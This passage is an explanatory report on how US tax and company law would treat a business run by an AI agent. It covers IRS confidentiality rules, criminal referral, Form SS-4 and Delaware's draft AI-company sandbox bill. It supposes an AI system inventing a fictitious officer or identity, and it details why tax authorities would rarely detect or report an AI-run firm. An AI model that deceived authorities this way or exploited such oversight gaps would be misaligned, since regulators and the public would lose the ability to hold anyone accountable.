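State company law is less clear. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a 2023 essay in *Science* in which John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, argued that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by an AI agent. Government Technology reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told a state commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC, because state rules have "human touches"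 built in. The two views are compatible, since a human can form a company and then let software run it.

Delaware corporations need human directors, and directors who sign whatever the software produces may be failing in their duties to the company. Shareholders normally enforce those duties in court, and the IRS does not enforce them.

The examiner also couldn't freely pass this finding to someone else. Section 6103 makes tax returns and "return information" confidential, and return information includes almost anything the IRS collects while determining whether someone owes tax. That would include an examiner's note that software runs B. An official who willfully disclosed it without authority would commit a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison.

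The law has many exceptions. These are the most relevant:

| Who could learn of it | Condition | Would it apply to B? |
|---|---|---|
| Other IRS staff | They need it for tax administration | Yes, if it bears on B's tax |
| A state tax agency | It asks in writing, for state tax purposes | Possibly |
| Federal investigators of non-tax crimes | A federal judge orders disclosure | Only if they were already investigating a crime |
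| The federal agency that enforces a particular criminal law | The information may be evidence of a crime and did not come from the taxpayer | Only if there were signs of a crime |
| Federal or state law enforcement | Somebody is in imminent danger of death or injury | Only if the facts showed such a danger |
| Congress's tax committees | The chair asks in writing | Yes, if one asked |

Whether the fourth exception applies depends on who supplied the information. If B's officer described suspicious payments in an interview, the IRS could not pass that account to the FBI on its own initiative, because it came from the taxpayer, but it could pass on a contractor's tip about the same payments. The emergency exception doesn't have this restriction, so the IRS could warn the police of an imminent attack no matter who had mentioned it.

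A general belief that AI systems should not control money would satisfy none of these conditions. Even FinCEN, which is part of the Treasury like the IRS, could not receive the file just because it is interested in who controls companies. Tax authorities that noticed an AI running a law-abiding American firm would therefore generally not alert anyone. People who say the authorities would notice such a firm often assume that they would also alert someone.

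### When it becomes a criminal matter

An examiner who suspects tax fraud consults a manager and a specialist fraud adviser. If they find firm signs of fraud, the examiner stops the audit without telling the company why and refers the case to IRS Criminal Investigation. Special agents there decide whether to take it. Courts have objected when examiners deceived taxpayers during a civil audit to gather evidence for a criminal case.

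Tax crimes generally require willfulness, meaning the person knew of a legal duty and intentionally broke it. An officer who signs a return believing a material figure is false can be guilty even if the company owes no extra tax. Prosecutors would have little reason to pursue an officer who signed an accurate return without reading it.

A false identity is much more serious. Suppose somebody had invented B's president and supplied a social security number for the name. Whoever knowingly did this could face charges over the signature and the number, and using a real person's identity can add a mandatory two years in prison in some fraud cases. The invalid signature might also mean that the usual three-year limit on assessing tax never started.

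Another possible false statement predates the company's first return. To get an employer identification number, a company must name a "responsible party" on Form SS-4. For most private companies, this is an individual whose control over the company's money or assets lets them direct it in practice. The applicant signs under penalty of perjury. Of the ordinary federal tax forms, Form SS-4 comes closest to recording the Controller.

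B could still complete it honestly, because the definition depends on the power to direct the company, and B's investor has that power but does not use it. Naming a president who could not overrule the AI system or touch the bank account would be false. In Knobel's extreme case, where an AI system sets up a company that no human owns or controls, there would be no true answer.

That case would also be hard to prosecute. If no human knew that the AI system had invented an officer, no human acted willfully. A company can be guilty of a crime through the acts of its employees and agents, but whether software could supply the intent is unsettled.

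Criminal cases are rare. The IRS completed 2,850 criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, of which 1,085 concerned tax crimes connected with legal activities. An otherwise lawful AI-run firm would fall into that category. The rest concerned drugs or illegal income, such as laundered money.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware is considering a type of company that would openly declare its AI manager. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, would let companies test an "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC, in a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, the state supervises a limited trial and can waive some of its own rules. The program would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months.

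An AI agent would manage an AIC, which would have a single owner, called the member. If the company had enough capital, the member would generally not be liable for what the AI did. The exceptions include using the company for fraud and letting it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

Supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business and that the law needs someone to hold responsible. Spotlight Delaware reports that the state would also gain from formation fees. The state already collects more than $2 billion a year in company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Norm Ai, Nay's company, leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework, so the best-known case for the plan comes from people with a stake in it.

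On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into Delaware's plan. The committee's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, cites potential harm and a lack of transparency. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. The article also quotes Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, who considers the liability shield too generous.

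Quinn reports that as of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the General Assembly. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need votes from three-fifths of the members elected to each house. Comer's inquiry may end before then. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) identifies Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, as the committee's incoming chair, and he could drop or continue the inquiry. Either chair would need special authorization from the House to see a particular firm's tax return, because Oversight is not one of the tax committees.

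If the draft became law, an official could tell that an AI agent manages an AIC from its name, which would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase, and from its public certificate, which would have to declare the AI manager. The AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record. An IRS examiner could ask for that record and see who had made each decision, information that ordinary companies don't have to record.

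The human behind an AIC could be harder to identify. One chapter of the Delaware General Assembly draft lets an individual be the member, but the sandbox chapter admits only entities formed in Delaware, so the public certificate would name another company. An individual would have to serve as the state's point of contact, but many of the records companies gave the sandbox's officials would be exempt from public disclosure.

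An AIC might not file its own federal income tax return either. Delaware would treat it as a partnership for state tax, but the draft cannot determine its federal tax treatment. Under the usual federal rules for a business with one owner, an AIC that did not elect to be taxed as a corporation would probably count as part of its member, and its income would go on the member's return.

Companies might also delete the logs before the IRS needed them. The draft requires companies to keep sandbox records for two years after they leave the program. If a test ended on December 31, 2028, that requirement would end on December 31, 2030. But the IRS could normally assess more tax on the member's 2028 return until April 2032 if the member were a C corporation that filed on time. Federal law also requires taxpayers to keep records that support their returns, but a log of management decisions might not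 count as one.

The draft would do less for firms like Andon Market. It allows tests only with a "counterparty", defined as an entity and not an individual, so an AIC apparently could not run a shop for ordinary customers. It also does not require existing AI-run firms to become AICs or penalize them if they don't, so an examiner who found software running Company B would have no new violation to report.

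Information would mostly flow from Delaware to the IRS. Delaware's sandbox officials could give an AIC's records to federal agencies, including the IRS. But if an IRS examiner learned during an audit that B was AI-run, section 6103 would generally prevent the examiner from telling the Delaware Secretary of State, who would chair the committee in charge of AICs.
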